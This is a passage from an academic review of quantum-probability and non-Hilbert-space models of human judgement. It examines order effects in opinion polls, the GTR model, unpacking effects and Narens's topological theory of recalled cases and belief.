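| Yes to both | .4899 | .5625 | .3379 | .4156 |
| Yes to Clinton or Rose only | .0447 | .0255 | .3241 | .1234 |
| Yes to Gore or Jackson only | .1767 | .1991 | .0178 | .0671 |
| No to both | .2887 | .2129 | .3202 | .3939 |

Clinton scored 59% after Gore and 53% before him, while Gore scored 67% after Clinton and 76% before him. Both baseball players scored about 12 percentage points lower when they came second.

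Quantum theory allows order effects but restricts them. In a plane, the chance of moving from "yes" on one question to "yes" on the other is the same as the chance of moving from "no" to "no". Call it c. Whatever people say first, they give the same answer to the other question with probability c, and c is the same in both orders. The share of people who give matching answers therefore can't depend on the order. This is the QQ equality, which Zheng Wang and Busemeyer derived for quantum models of any dimension:

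p(yes to both) + p(no to both) is the same in both orders

In the Clinton and Gore poll, the two totals were .779 and .775, a difference of .003. With about 500 people in each half, chance would produce a larger difference most of the time. In the baseball poll, the totals were .658 and .810, a difference of −.151, far too large to be due to chance.

Wang and Busemeyer attribute the failure to a difference in procedure. The interviewer told people why each baseball player was banned just before asking about him, so by the second question people had heard new information as well as the first question. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi reply that this information could have been part of the question, in which case the equality should have held.

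They have a better argument in a stricter equality, which the plane model also implies. People should be as likely to match a "yes" as to match a "no", since both chances equal c. Written with the four shares from the half who heard question A first, this becomes

p(A yes, B no) × p(A no, B no) = p(A no, B yes) × p(A yes, B yes)

In the Clinton and Gore poll, 92% of people who said yes to Clinton also said yes to Gore, but only 62% of those who said no to Clinton also said no to Gore. The two sides of the equation differ by .07, when the largest possible difference is .25. In the baseball poll, the corresponding figures are 51% and 95%, and the two sides differ by .10. Telling people about the players does not explain this failure, because Aerts and colleagues show that if information only rotates the state, the QQ equality can fail by any amount but the stricter equation must still hold.

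### An exact fit

The GTR model reproduces both polls exactly. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi assume that a question has the same band whether it comes first or second, and that each band can break only on one stretch and the particle always lands there. The model then has seven parameters: an ε and a d for each of the two bands, the angle between the bands, and the angle between the state and each "yes" point. The data leave one parameter free, so Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi set ε for the first question to .5.

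| Parameter | Clinton (A) and Gore (B) | Rose (A) and Jackson (B) |
|---|---|---|
| ε and d for A | .50 and .08 | .50 and −.05 |
| ε and d for B | .59 and −.17 | .68 and .30 |
| cos of the angle between the bands | .32 | .31 |
| cos of the angle between the state and "yes" to A | .11 | .11 |
| cos of the angle between the state and "yes" to B | .13 | .27 |

Because the bands are off-centre, matching "yes" answers and matching "no" answers have different probabilities. Someone who has just said yes to Clinton lands on Gore's band at .32, near the upper end of the stretch where it can break, and will almost certainly say yes to Gore. Someone who has said no to Clinton lands at −.32, well inside that stretch, and is much less certain to say no to Gore.

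However, the exact fit does not test the model. Each poll gives eight shares, but the four in each order sum to 1, so only six are independent, and a model with seven parameters can easily reproduce six numbers.

The model excludes very little. In its formulas, cos θ/ε for the Gore band, where θ is now the angle between the two bands, equals the amount by which saying yes to Clinton raises the chance of saying yes to Gore (from .38 to .92). For the Clinton band, it equals the amount by which yes to Gore raises the chance of yes to Clinton (from .11 to .74). Since ε is always positive, both amounts must have the same sign. Almost any pair of results that meets this condition can be fitted exactly by making both stretches short enough. The model would be refuted only if yes to one candidate made yes to the other more likely, while yes to the other made yes to the first less likely.

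A better test would estimate a question's band from one pair of questions, then use it to predict answers when the same question is paired with a different one. The assumption that a band does not depend on what came before would make this test possible, but the two polls share no question.

The GTR model also has difficulty with the QQ equality, because nothing in the model requires it. For Clinton and Gore, the model gives the difference between the two totals as .047 minus .051. The first term comes from the different sizes of the breakable stretches and the second from their off-centre positions, and the two happen to nearly cancel. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi attribute this to a "fortuitous circumstance". That is plausible for one poll, but Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues report in *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) that order effects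 generally satisfy the equality. If so, the GTR model needs the same coincidence each time, whereas the quantum model predicted the equality.

### People who repeat their answers

The stronger case against Hilbert space models came partly from their supporters. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014), which Busemeyer co-wrote, showed that the standard quantum models can't combine order effects with response replicability.

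An example in the plane shows the conflict. Suppose that answers to the two questions match with probability .75, and that someone says yes to Clinton, answers the Gore question, and then hears the Clinton question again. The person says yes to Gore and then yes to Clinton with probability .75 × .75, and no to Gore and then yes to Clinton with probability .25 × .25, so the person repeats the first answer with probability .625. Repetition is certain only if the two questions are compatible, and then their order doesn't matter. The generalised, blurred measurements that Miyadera and Phillips used don't help, because replicability forces them to be ordinary projections.

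The GTR model avoids the conflict by letting a person's band change. Suppose someone has said yes to both Clinton and Gore. If the Clinton band stayed the same, the chance of another yes would be only 74%. The model makes the part of the band above the particle's landing point unbreakable, because a break there would pull the particle to "no". The rest of the band keeps its shape, and a second yes is certain. The change need not be permanent. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi imagine asking next whether newspaper reports of a new scandal have reduced the person's trust in Clinton. If the person says yes, the particle can land where the shortened band is still breakable, so the answer to the original question becomes uncertain again.

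This shows that the model is consistent with replicability, but not that it explains it, because the new band is defined as the one that makes people repeat their answers. A different rule for changing the band would make them contradict themselves, and the mechanism does not determine which rule people follow.

It is also unclear how often people repeat their answers. *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (2025) treats this repetition as evident without experiment. *Quantum-like modeling in biology with open quantum systems and instruments* (2020) attributes it to respondents in the Clinton and Gore poll, but the poll asked each person each question only once. Aerts and colleagues acknowledge that the effect lacks clear experimental confirmation. In the one relevant experiment that Busemeyer and colleagues describe, some people changed their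 answers and others repeated them. The result is disputed because the instructions told people to reconsider.

### Replies that keep Hilbert space

Aerts and colleagues call the structure of the poll data "irreducibly non-Hilbertian", but they have shown this only for a two-dimensional Hilbert space. In a larger one, the stricter equality need not hold, although the QQ equality still does. For example, suppose that a state has equal weight in two separate planes. In one plane, the probability of yes to Clinton is .9 and the probability of matching answers is .9. In the other, these probabilities are .1 and .5. Then 86% of those who say yes to Clinton also say yes to Gore, while 54% of those who say no to Clinton also say no to Gore. The Clinton and Gore poll had the same pattern.

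Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi accept that more dimensions might work, but cite a warning by Boyer-Kassem and colleagues that adding them is ad hoc without a justification. This is a fair objection, though it is weaker against Busemeyer's approach, which used many dimensions from the start. More dimensions do not help with response replicability, because the argument of Khrennikov and colleagues holds in any number of dimensions.

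Masanao Ozawa and Andrei Khrennikov found a way around that argument in 2021 using quantum instruments. An instrument gives the probability of each answer and the person's state afterwards. Projection is one kind of instrument, but others can leave the person in a different state. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) reports that Ozawa and Khrennikov proved instruments can produce order effects, response replicability and the QQ equality at the same time.

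In Busemeyer and colleagues' model, everyone starts with a definite opinion on both questions and reacts to answering a question in one of three ways. Some people keep both opinions, conforming people change their other opinion, if necessary, to agree with the answer they have just given, and contrasting people change it to disagree. Nobody changes the opinion they have just expressed, so if the question comes up again, everyone repeats their answer.

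The QQ equality follows from the three reactions. People who conform always give matching answers and people who contrast never do, whichever question comes first. The others give matching answers only if their opinions already matched. The share of matching answers is therefore the same in both orders, so the model could not fit the baseball poll.

The model can reproduce the Clinton and Gore poll with fewer than one person in ten changing an opinion. Suppose that 7.4% of people trust Gore but not Clinton and conform, and 2.1% trust both and contrast. The rest have fixed opinions: 48.9% trust both, 21.4% trust neither, 2.5% trust only Clinton and 17.7% trust only Gore. The model then matches all eight shares in the table to within a tenth of a percentage point. This fit is no more of a test than the GTR model's, since the full model has 12 kinds of people.

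Ozawa and Khrennikov use the mathematics of quantum measurement, but their model has no interference. Busemeyer and colleagues note that the two questions are compatible in this model, and that answering only moves a person from one definite set of opinions to another. Ordinary probability can describe this just as well, as a population in which some people change their minds when they answer. So the polls do not rule out ordinary probability, though they do rule out the idea that people simply report fixed opinions.

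Busemeyer has developed two alternatives that keep incompatible questions and add a memory. In the earlier one, an answer leaves a record in memory. When the question comes up again, some people judge it afresh and may change their answer, while others copy the record. In the newer one, from Busemeyer and colleagues in 2025, the memory for each question is "yes", "no" or empty. People answer from their beliefs if it is empty and otherwise repeat the stored answer. Both models explain order effects by interference and repetition by recall. A person can therefore repeat a remembered yes to the Clinton question without still being sure of it.

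This makes response replicability a less serious problem for Hilbert space models, because any theory of judgement has to allow for people remembering their earlier answers. Experimental psychologists have long put unrelated questions between repetitions to prevent such remembering. The same point weakens the case for the GTR model, whose changing bands have the same effect as memory.

*Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (2024) moves beyond Hilbert space by restating order effects in a framework that includes both classical and quantum probability. It defines an order effect as two instruments giving different results when applied in opposite orders. This definition does not require the Born rule, but it does not predict the size of the effect.

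An experiment could settle one disagreement between the rival models by asking people the Clinton question, then the Gore question, then the Clinton question again. Under Ozawa and Khrennikov's model and the 2025 model, everyone must give the same answer to the Clinton question both times. Under Busemeyer's earlier model, some people can change their answer, as they can under the GTR model if their bands do not fully adjust. The experiment would need to leave out the instruction to reconsider, and to distinguish people who remember their first answer from people who reach it again.

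## The tension-reduction model applied to unpacking

In the GTR model, people can repeat an earlier answer because their bands change. Aerts and his colleagues also let bands vary to explain unpacking, giving each wording of a question its own band. They first use the election item from Rottenstreich and Tversky's study to argue that Hilbert space cannot represent unpacking effects.

### Merging two answers into one

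Physicists call a measurement degenerate when it groups several finer outcomes into one. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015), in *The GTR-model*, illustrate this with a coin that can land on heads, tails or its edge. An experimenter may see how the coin landed but record only "tails" or "not tails". Or a colleague may look first. If the coin shows tails, the colleague leaves it alone. Otherwise, the colleague places it on a table with tails up, so nobody else can tell whether it landed on heads or its edge. In both cases, the probability of "not tails" is the sum of the probabilities of heads and edge.

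Aerts and colleagues apply this to a question with three answers, in which the next American president will be an Independent, a Republican or a Democrat. The packed question offers only "non-Democrat" and "Democrat". Every non-Democrat in the example is an Independent or a Republican, so they treat the packed question as the degenerate version of the three-answer question. Only one answer can be true, so in Hilbert space the three answers lie at right angles, and by Pythagoras' theorem

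p(non-Democrat) = p(Independent) + p(Republican)

A total unpacking effect violates this equation. Aerts and colleagues conclude that Hilbert space can't consistently represent the relation between the two questions.

Both quantum theory and ordinary probability require this equation. It even holds in the GTR model if the membrane stays the same. Merging two answers in that model means fusing two of the membrane's three regions, so that a break anywhere in the fused region gives "non-Democrat". The probability of such a break is the sum of the probabilities for the two original regions. The argument therefore rules out any theory in which a packed question only merges answers.

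### Where the argument could fail

Busemeyer and colleagues avoid the equation by assuming that people consider one of the parts before the whole. Aerts and colleagues object that nothing in the experiments makes people do so, and that this account ignores the logical relation between the two questions. These objections are reasonable, but the argument from degenerate measurements also has weak points.

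It assumes that both questions act on the same state. Aerts and colleagues say that the questionnaire helps to prepare the state, so different wording might prepare a different state. The two questions could then have different probabilities without violating the Born rule. For example, a particle that lands at −.6 on a uniform band gives "yes" with probability .20. If the new wording turns the state by 7 degrees, the particle lands at −.5 and the probability becomes .25.

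Aerts and colleagues could reply that the state belongs to the concept "the winner of the next US presidential election", which is the same in every version, and that the wording changes only the available answers. But they also say that adding "juicy" changes the state of the concept "fruits", and they give no rule for deciding when extra words change the state and when they change the band.

The design of the original experiment raises another problem. Its participants formed four groups, and each group judged one description:

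- non-Democrat
- Independent rather than Republican or Democrat
- Republican rather than Independent or Democrat
- Independent or Republican rather than Democrat

Aerts and colleagues describe this as a single measurement with five outcomes, but the outcomes of a measurement must exclude one another, and a Republican president is also a non-Democrat. It makes more sense to treat the groups as answering four separate questions.

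The equation still holds after this change. "Republican rather than Independent or Democrat" also merges two answers, so it is another degenerate version of the three-answer question. If the state is the same for all four groups, the separate judgements must also add up in Hilbert space.

The GTR model's own explanation works less well when people judge outcomes in separate questions. The probabilities of a membrane's answers sum to 1, however unevenly it breaks. The physicians in Tel Aviv gave four exhaustive outcomes a total of 164%, so no single membrane can describe their judgements. The model would need a separate band for each outcome, and it does not specify how those bands are related.

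The Stanford doctors' judgements fit the argument better than the election item does. The short and long lists of diagnoses they were given were close to a degenerate question and its finer version. Their judgements departed from the equation by 19 percentage points, although a tendency to give each listed option an equal share of the probability could also explain the gap.

### Judging a probability and choosing an answer

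The GTR model gives the probability that a person will choose a given answer, whereas participants in most unpacking experiments state a probability themselves. *First steps to a constructor theory of cognition* (2019) warns that modellers should consider carefully how judged probabilities relate to the frequency of choices.

Suppose everyone thinks a Democrat has a 40% chance of winning, a Republican 35% and an Independent 25%. Asked whether "Democrat" or "non-Democrat" is more likely, they all choose "non-Democrat", because 60% is more than 40%. If "non-Democrat" is unpacked into "Republican" and "Independent", they all choose "Democrat", because it is the most likely of the three. Unpacking cuts the share choosing a non-Democrat from 100% to zero, although everyone's beliefs satisfy the rules of probability.

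Choices can therefore violate the equation even when beliefs satisfy it. To apply the GTR model to stated probabilities, one has to assume that a person who says "25%" has a band that would produce "yes" a quarter of the time. This may be true, but it is an extra assumption about how people turn beliefs into numbers.

### A band for each wording

Aerts and colleagues attribute unpacking effects to the way people choose among answers. The Born rule allows only one way of choosing, but they think it more natural for people's tendency to choose an answer to depend on the alternatives they see. In the GTR model, the packed and unpacked questions can therefore have different breaking densities.

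The homicide judgements can illustrate this. Suppose that the concept's state is such that the particle lands at −.6 on the band for "homicide". If the band can break anywhere, the probability of "yes" is ½(1 − .6) = .20, which is the median for the packed description. Now suppose that the band for "homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance" can break only between −1 and .6. This is a stretch of length 1.6, and the particle goes to "yes" if the break falls in the .4 between −1 and −.6. The probability is .4/1.6 = .25, the median for the list. In the notation of the earlier formula, d is −.2 and ε is .8:

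p(yes) = ½(1 + (−.6 + .2)/.8) = .25

The state is the same in both cases. The list makes the part of the band nearest to "yes" unbreakable, where a break would have taken the particle to "no". In psychological terms, the list removes some of the ways a person could have arrived at "no".

Modelling a total effect requires a triangular membrane with corners for a stranger, an acquaintance and an accident. If the particle lands where a uniform membrane would give these answers probabilities of .10, .10 and .80, merging the first two gives "homicide" a probability of .20. If the membrane for the three-answer question is instead 1.5 times as likely to break in each of the two small regions as their areas imply, and .875 times as likely in the large one, the probabilities become .15, .15 and .70. The two kinds of homicide then total .30, so the total effect is 10 percentage points. These are the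 medians from the homicide experiment, although participants there judged the two kinds in separate questions.

### The same "no" with a different "yes"

Aerts and colleagues think that a change of density is not enough to explain the implicit effect. The packed question about the election offers the answers "non-Democrat" and "Democrat", and the unpacked one offers "Independent or Republican" and "Democrat". Since the questions share the answer "Democrat", choosing it should leave the concept in the same state in both cases.

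Under the Born rule, the probability of "Democrat" depends only on the initial state and on how that answer is represented, so it is the same for both questions. The probability of the other answer is also the same, because the two probabilities sum to one. This holds in a Hilbert space of any dimension, so an implicit effect would again violate the rule.

The extended Bloch representation allows uneven bands, but Aerts and colleagues consider it too restrictive here. Because the ends of a band are opposite points on its sphere, two bands that share the "Democrat" end must also share the other end, so the answers "non-Democrat" and "Independent or Republican" would leave the concept in the same state. They want these states to differ, and say that the full GTR model allows this because its bands can share only one end.

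This step isn't needed to match the judgements. In the homicide illustration, both bands could have the same ends, and changing the density alone raised the probability from .20 to .25. The full model is needed only if the two "yes" states differ, and an experimenter can't tell that from a single probability judgement. The experimenter would have to ask a follow-up question and see whether people answered it differently after the two wordings. Atypical examples did have such an after-effect in the guessing game about photographs, but memory of the earlier answer could explain it without any change in the state of the concept.

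The GTR model also has a geometrical difficulty, because Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi require all its bands and membranes to share a centre and all their corners to lie at distance 1 from it. A band centred there with "Democrat" at one end must have the opposite point at its other end, so the full model, as they set it out, rules out the arrangement just as the sphere does. They could avoid the problem by treating each question as a triangle with two merged answers, since two triangles can share a centre and one corner while their other corners differ.

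### Fitting any pair of judgements

The account's main weakness is that it rules out almost no results. For any landing point between the two ends and any probability between 0 and 1, some band gives "yes" that probability. Such a band has a breakable stretch around the landing point, with the right share of it on the "no" side. The table gives bands of this kind for results from earlier experiments and for one invented result. In each case the packed question has a uniform band, and the unpacked question has the same landing point.

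| Unpacked description | Packed judgement | Landing point | Unpacked judgement | Where the new band can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide by a stranger or by an acquaintance | .20 | −.60 | .25 | −1 to .60 |
| Homicide by day or by night | .20 | −.60 | .20 | Anywhere |
| Sarah hates "horses or some other types of pets" | .562 | .12 | .446 | −.58 to 1 |
| Invented: a list that raises "homicide" to .90 | .20 | −.60 | .90 | −1 to −.56 |

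The model fits the invented result as easily as the real ones. It also does not explain why naming killers, but not times of day, should make part of the band unbreakable.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi anticipate the objection that their model has too many free parameters. They reply that nobody rejects general relativity for allowing any distribution of matter and energy. The comparison doesn't yet hold, because astronomers can estimate the Sun's mass from the orbits of the planets and then predict how much the Sun bends starlight. So far, the only way to find a band is from the answers it is supposed to explain. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi also say that people make the same complaint about models that use the Born rule, and it does apply to the quantum account of unpacking, whose angles are freely chosen.

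Aerts and colleagues fitted the model to the two opinion polls on order effects, but not to any unpacking data. For unpacking, they argued only that different densities would make the effects possible. The abstract of a later conference version, *Quantum cognition beyond Hilbert space* (Aerts, Beltran and colleagues, 2017), nevertheless lists unpacking effects among those the model describes successfully.

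The model's explanation of the Born rule creates a further difficulty. In most unpacking experiments each person answers only one question, so in a large and diverse sample the differences between people's bands should average out. Answers to the packed and unpacked questions would then both follow the rule, and the implicit effect should disappear. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi allow exceptions, for instance when some ways of choosing are missing from the whole group. A list might remove some of these for everyone who reads it, but they do not say which ones a given list would remove. The model is therefore compatible both with an effect that persists in large samples and with one that fades.

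### The proposed experiment

Because the original election study did not use the three questions in their argument, Aerts and colleagues propose repeating it with three measurements:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Packed | Non-Democrat; Democrat |
| Implicitly unpacked | Independent or Republican rather than a Democrat; Democrat |
| Fully unpacked | Independent; Republican; Democrat |

Giving each question to a separate group would measure the implicit, explicit and total effects. No one seems to have published this experiment.

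A test that recorded only people's choices would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, if about half of each group chose a non-Democrat. Asking people to state probabilities would require fewer participants, because each person would provide more information. It would also avoid the problem that people with consistent beliefs can choose differently when one answer is divided into two.

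A pull towards equal shares would complicate the result in either case, because the fully unpacked question raises the equal share for "non-Democrat" from 1/2 to 2/3. The researchers could reduce this problem by adding a fourth group whose question divides "Democrat" into two kinds and leaves "non-Democrat" whole. The pull should lower judgements of "non-Democrat" in this group by about as much as it raises them in the fully unpacked group.

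A large difference between the groups would be evidence against treating the packed question as a simple merger of answers. However, it would not specifically support the GTR model, because support theory also predicts a difference and the GTR model could have matched any result.

### A constraint that would make the model testable

For order effects, Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi assumed that a question keeps its band when the state changes. The same assumption would make the unpacking account testable. Each description would have a fixed band, and the experimenter would change the state by giving people different evidence about the death.

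If the band for "homicide" is uniform and the band for the list of killers can break only between −1 and .60, the judgement of the list must always be 1.25 times that of the packed description, until it reaches 1. Support theory makes a different prediction. In the earlier conversion of the homicide judgements, the packed description had a support of 15, the list 20 and accidental death 60. Suppose that new evidence lowers only the support for accidental death:

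| Packed judgement | List, with fixed bands | List, with fixed supports |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | .25 | .25 |
| .40 | .50 | .47 |
| .80 | 1.00 | .84 |

The last row would be the easiest to test. People who think a homicide 80% likely would have to become certain of it after reading the list, which seems implausible. A smoother density could avoid this, but it would have to fit the judgements at every level of evidence.

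If the packed band can also be uneven, the test becomes weaker. As long as the two bands are fixed and have the same ends, evidence that raises the packed judgement can never lower the judgement of the list. Most theories of unpacking would make the same prediction.

Fixed bands would still not explain why different lists have different effects. To explain this, the model would need a rule that assigns each list a band based on something measured beforehand, such as how typical the list's examples are. A researcher could work out the rule from some lists and use it to predict judgements of others.

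### Later work by the group

The group went on to develop the general framework, for instance in *Quantum cognition goes beyond-quantum* (2018), which models the "collective participant", all the respondents treated as one mind. It cites Tversky and Koehler's paper on support theory. The group does not seem to have published a later paper that fits the model to unpacking data.

Sozzo, a member of the group, has since defended Hilbert space for judgements of this sort in *Explaining versus Describing Human Decisions Hilbert Space Structures in Decision Theory* (2019). He considers Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "yellow or black" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities for the three colours makes both choices maximise expected utility. In an earlier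 experiment with 200 people, 163 preferred the bet on red and 156 preferred the bet on "yellow or black".

In Sozzo's model, each choice puts the concept of the urn into a different state, because people react to the unknown proportion, and the Born rule then applies as usual. The argument from degenerate measurements leaves this possibility open. Applied to unpacking, it would mean that a list changes the state but not the Born rule. The model is also flexible, because its states and measurements are chosen to reproduce the two observed shares, and Sozzo acknowledges that extra parameters in quantum models may fit data without explaining them.

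Sozzo still accepts that order effects may need a model more general than Hilbert space, but suggests looking for failures of the Hilbert space model outside individual judgements and decisions. Unpacking effects occur in individual judgements, so on this view they would be a poor reason to give up the Born rule.

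## Probability on events without ordinary complements

The GTR model changes the assumptions about how a person arrives at an answer, whereas the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens changes the events. In ordinary probability, every event has a complement, which contains all the outcomes outside it, so exactly one of the two must happen. Narens keeps this rule for what a description means but drops it for the cases that the description brings to mind. His theory does not use Hilbert space.

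### Cases for and cases against

Narens treats a description's meaning as an ordinary set of outcomes. The judgement depends on a mental representation, written c, which is the set of clear cases that come to mind while a person judges the description. For "homicide", these might include a shooting in the news and a murder in the person's home town.

The person then thinks of some deaths that were not homicides, as evidence against homicide. Narens calls this set the recall complement. It need not contain every other death, so a death can be missing from both sets. It also need not correspond to any description. The deaths that someone thinks of as evidence against "homicide" may differ from those the same person would think of when given the description "a death that was not a homicide".

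If S is the support that a set of cases provides, the judged probability is

P = S(c) / (S(c) + S(recall complement of c))

In support theory, the second term in the denominator corresponds to a description of the alternative, whereas here it corresponds to whatever the person happens to compare with the focal description.

The representations need not be ordered the same way as the meanings. Settlement is only one way for a lawsuit to end without a verdict, but "settlement" may bring more cases to mind than "an outcome other than a judicial verdict", which would explain why the attorneys' median was higher for settlement.

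To explain unpacking, Narens assumes that a list brings to mind every case that the packed description does, and perhaps more. Judging the parts separately may bring up more still:

c(packed) ⊆ c(list) ⊆ c(first part) ∪ c(second part)

A ⊆ B means that B contains every case in A, and A ∪ B is the set of all cases in A or B. Narens assumes that support increases from a set to a larger set that contains it. People may also pay more attention to the focal set than to the recall complement, which would raise every separate judgement.

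### Open sets and forgotten cases

Narens models the representations as open sets, a concept from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and boundaries. On the number line, a set is open if, for every number in it, the set also contains all the numbers close enough to it on either side. The set of positive numbers is open, because even .001 has smaller positive numbers to its left.

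The pseudo-complement of an open set is the largest open set that lies entirely outside it. The pseudo-complement of the positive numbers is the negative numbers. It can't include zero, because any open set containing zero also contains some positive numbers. The two sets together therefore leave out zero, the boundary between them.

The set of all real numbers except zero has an empty pseudo-complement, because the only open set lying outside it is the empty set. The pseudo-complement of the empty set is the whole line. Taking the pseudo-complement twice therefore adds the missing zero, whereas taking an ordinary complement twice always gives back the original set.

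For an example about memory, let the homicides be the numbers between 0 and 1, and let all other deaths be the numbers between 2 and 3. Someone judging "homicide" thinks of every homicide except the two at .3 and .7. The pseudo-complement of the recalled homicides contains only the other deaths, because the two forgotten points do not form an open set. The pseudo-complement of the other deaths is the full set of homicides, including the two forgotten ones.

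Narens interprets the open set as the cases a person recalls, and its boundary as the clear cases they fail to recall. Taking the pseudo-complement twice gives all the cases the person would recognise as clear homicides if shown them. This fits the common finding that recognising is easier than recalling. The recall complement is usually smaller than the pseudo-complement because it contains only the other deaths that come to mind.

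Pseudo-complements behave like "not" in intuitionistic logic, which L. E. J. Brouwer developed for his view that mathematical objects are constructions of the mind. On this view, a mathematician may assert "A or not A" only after proving or refuting A. Showing that A cannot be refuted does not prove A, so "not not A" does not imply A. Narens similarly treats recall as a construction, so a homicide that a person has not called to mind cannot count towards either an event or its pseudo-complement, even if the person would recognise it at once.

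### The homicide judgements as counts of cases

If support is the number of cases recalled, and everyone recalls 60 accidental deaths as evidence against homicide, then the support values given earlier for Rottenstreich and Tversky's medians are numbers of recalled homicides, such as 15 for the packed description and 20 for the list of killers. These numbers increase in the order that Narens assumes, but they depend on the assumption about accidents. The list of killers would produce the same median if people still recalled 15 homicides but only 45 accidental deaths. The framework allows both explanations, and the medians fit both.

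The judgements about times of day are harder to explain by forgetting. People who judged homicide at night on its own must have recalled about 16 night-time killings, more than the 15 killings of any kind that people recalled for "homicide by day or by night", even though that description also mentions night. Narens's assumption permits this result, but it doesn't explain why mentioning night should help people's memory in one question and not in the other.

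### What the topology adds

The formula for judged probability uses only the support of two sets of cases, so its predictions would be the same if those sets had no topology. The topology describes how recall relates to recognition, and it affects the judgements only through that relation.

A theorem that Narens (2017) uses for another purpose in *Topological and Orthomodular Modeling of Context in Behavioral Science* restricts which cases can be recalled. If two open sets have no case in common, their double pseudo-complements have none in common either. "Homicide" and its unpacked version have the same recognised cases, so the cases recalled for one must overlap with those recalled for the other. Support theory does not impose this restriction, but the restriction is weak, since it requires only one shared case.

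Narens also defines probability functions on open sets. They give 1 to the whole space and 0 to the empty set, never give a larger set less than a smaller one, and satisfy

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∩ B)

where A ∩ B contains the cases that A and B share. Ordinary probability satisfies the same conditions. In fact, a standard theorem implies that every function of this kind is an ordinary, finitely additive probability function restricted to the open sets. If the positive and the negative numbers each have a probability of .45, for instance, the ordinary function gives zero the remaining .10. The theory therefore limits which events a person has beliefs about, and leaves the rules for adding probabilities as they were.

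Narens argues that such probabilities are rational in the sense that they don't expose a person to bets that are certain to lose money overall. This holds if each bet pays according to the person's own interpretation of the event. But real bets pay according to what the words mean, so someone who prices "homicide" and its unpacked version differently can still face a certain loss, as in the quantum account.

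Unlike support theory, the framework does not require the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite to sum to 1. They sum to 1 only if the cases set against an event provide the same support as those that come to mind when the opposite is the focal description, and vice versa. The framework can therefore accommodate the election study in which the two probabilities summed to about 1.2. This flexibility also makes it less able than support theory to explain why most studies find sums close to 1.

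Its main advantage is that memory can be measured without asking for probabilities. Experimenters could ask people to name cases for and against a description while judging it, then test which other cases they recognise. Nobody seems to have done this, and the related evidence is discouraging. In the experiments with similar and diverse examples, the number of further examples people could list did not explain their judgements, and the examples mattered even in the lottery question, which required no recall.

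Narens's theory excludes tasks in which people divide 100% among listed alternatives, as in the car fault tree, because they do not weigh each alternative against a separate recall complement.

### Lists that bring fewer cases to mind

Sloman and colleagues found that naming pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis lowered the judged probability of death from disease. Narens assumes that a list never removes cases, which rules this out unless the list also strengthens the evidence against. He acknowledges their work in a footnote but does not model their results.

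The simplest fix is to drop the assumption for some lists, so that the listed cases can replace others, as Sloman and colleagues suggested. Some replacement is compatible with the topology, because the two recalled sets need only overlap. The framework already allows a broader description to bring fewer cases to mind than a narrower one, so it is a small step to allow one of two descriptions with the same meaning to bring fewer cases to mind than the other.

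Narens describes the assumption as suited to availability, in which people judge probability by how easily cases come to mind, and suggests that other ways of judging may have their own logics. *A New Foundation for Support Theory* connects this kind of complement to judgements by resemblance as well. People probably judge by resemblance when asked which pets Sarah hates, so a different rule for the list would be reasonable. But, as with a repaired support theory, the researcher would need to know the rule before seeing the answers.

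### Belief functions and sums below 1

Narens calls an open set a refutation if it is the pseudo-complement of another set. The set of positive numbers and the set of negative numbers are examples, since each is the pseudo-complement of the other. *A theory of belief for scientific refutations* shows that the refutations form an ordinary Boolean structure, in which every event has a complement, but that a probability function restricted to them need not remain a probability function.

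The number line shows why. Within the refutations, "positive or negative" is the whole line, because the set without zero is not a refutation. With the probabilities above, the whole line has probability 1, but each half has .45, so a refutation and its opposite sum to only .90. Narens (2003), in *A theory of belief*, reports a sum of about .90 for the question of whether gasoline freezes at a higher temperature than alcohol. The missing .10 would represent belief that supports neither answer.

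In that study, the sum rose to about 1.01 when the question named both possibilities. The longer question gave people no new evidence, so the rise fits the study's explanation, that they had neglected the alternative, better than it fits a mere lack of evidence.

Glenn Shafer's belief functions, which build on work by the statistician Arthur Dempster, also leave some belief uncommitted, but they are functions on ordinary events. A person spreads a total of 1 over sets of possibilities instead of single ones. For example:

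- .10 for homicide by a stranger
- .05 for homicide by an acquaintance
- .10 for homicide, without favouring either kind of killer
- .75 for accidental death

The belief in an event is the sum of the amounts committed to the event itself and to each part of it. Belief in homicide is .25, but the beliefs in its two kinds sum to .15, so these beliefs are superadditive, unlike most people's judgements.

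The theory's second measure, plausibility, is the sum of all the amounts compatible with an event. A killing by a stranger has a plausibility of .20 and a killing by an acquaintance .15. These sum to .35, but homicide as a whole has a plausibility of .25. If people reported plausibility, their judgements would be subadditive.

This explanation also cannot produce the usual pattern, in which the sum is 1 for each possibility and its opposite but larger for finer divisions. If the plausibilities of each possibility and its opposite sum to 1, then no amount can cover more than one possibility. Plausibility then becomes ordinary probability, so finer divisions sum to 1 as well. Since both measures depend only on the event, neither allows an implicit unpacking effect.

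### Probability and definiteness

Narens's 2003 theory starts from a similar concern about weak evidence. It keeps ordinary events but gives each of them a second number besides its probability. In ordinary probability, if a and b are equally likely and one of them must happen, each has a probability of 1/2, and the same holds for another such pair c and d. A person may know a great deal about the first pair and nothing about the second. Narens thinks it reasonable to believe less strongly in c than in a, and therefore removes the axiom that forces the two beliefs to be equal. With the remaining axioms and some technical additions, he proves that strength of belief takes the form

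belief in A = definiteness of A × probability of A

Definiteness is roughly the opposite of ambiguity. A juror might give guilt the same probability, .998, in two trials but believe it more strongly when the evidence is physical than when it is circumstantial.

Narens applies the theory to Ellsberg's urn, with blue balls in place of the black ones. Each colour has a probability of 1/3, but he argues that "red" and "blue or yellow" should be more definite than "blue" and "red or yellow". If the definiteness is 1 for "red" and "blue or yellow", .7 for "blue" and .85 for "red or yellow", the beliefs are .33 for "red" against .23 for "blue", and .67 for "blue or yellow" against .57 for "red or yellow". These beliefs match the bets most people prefer.

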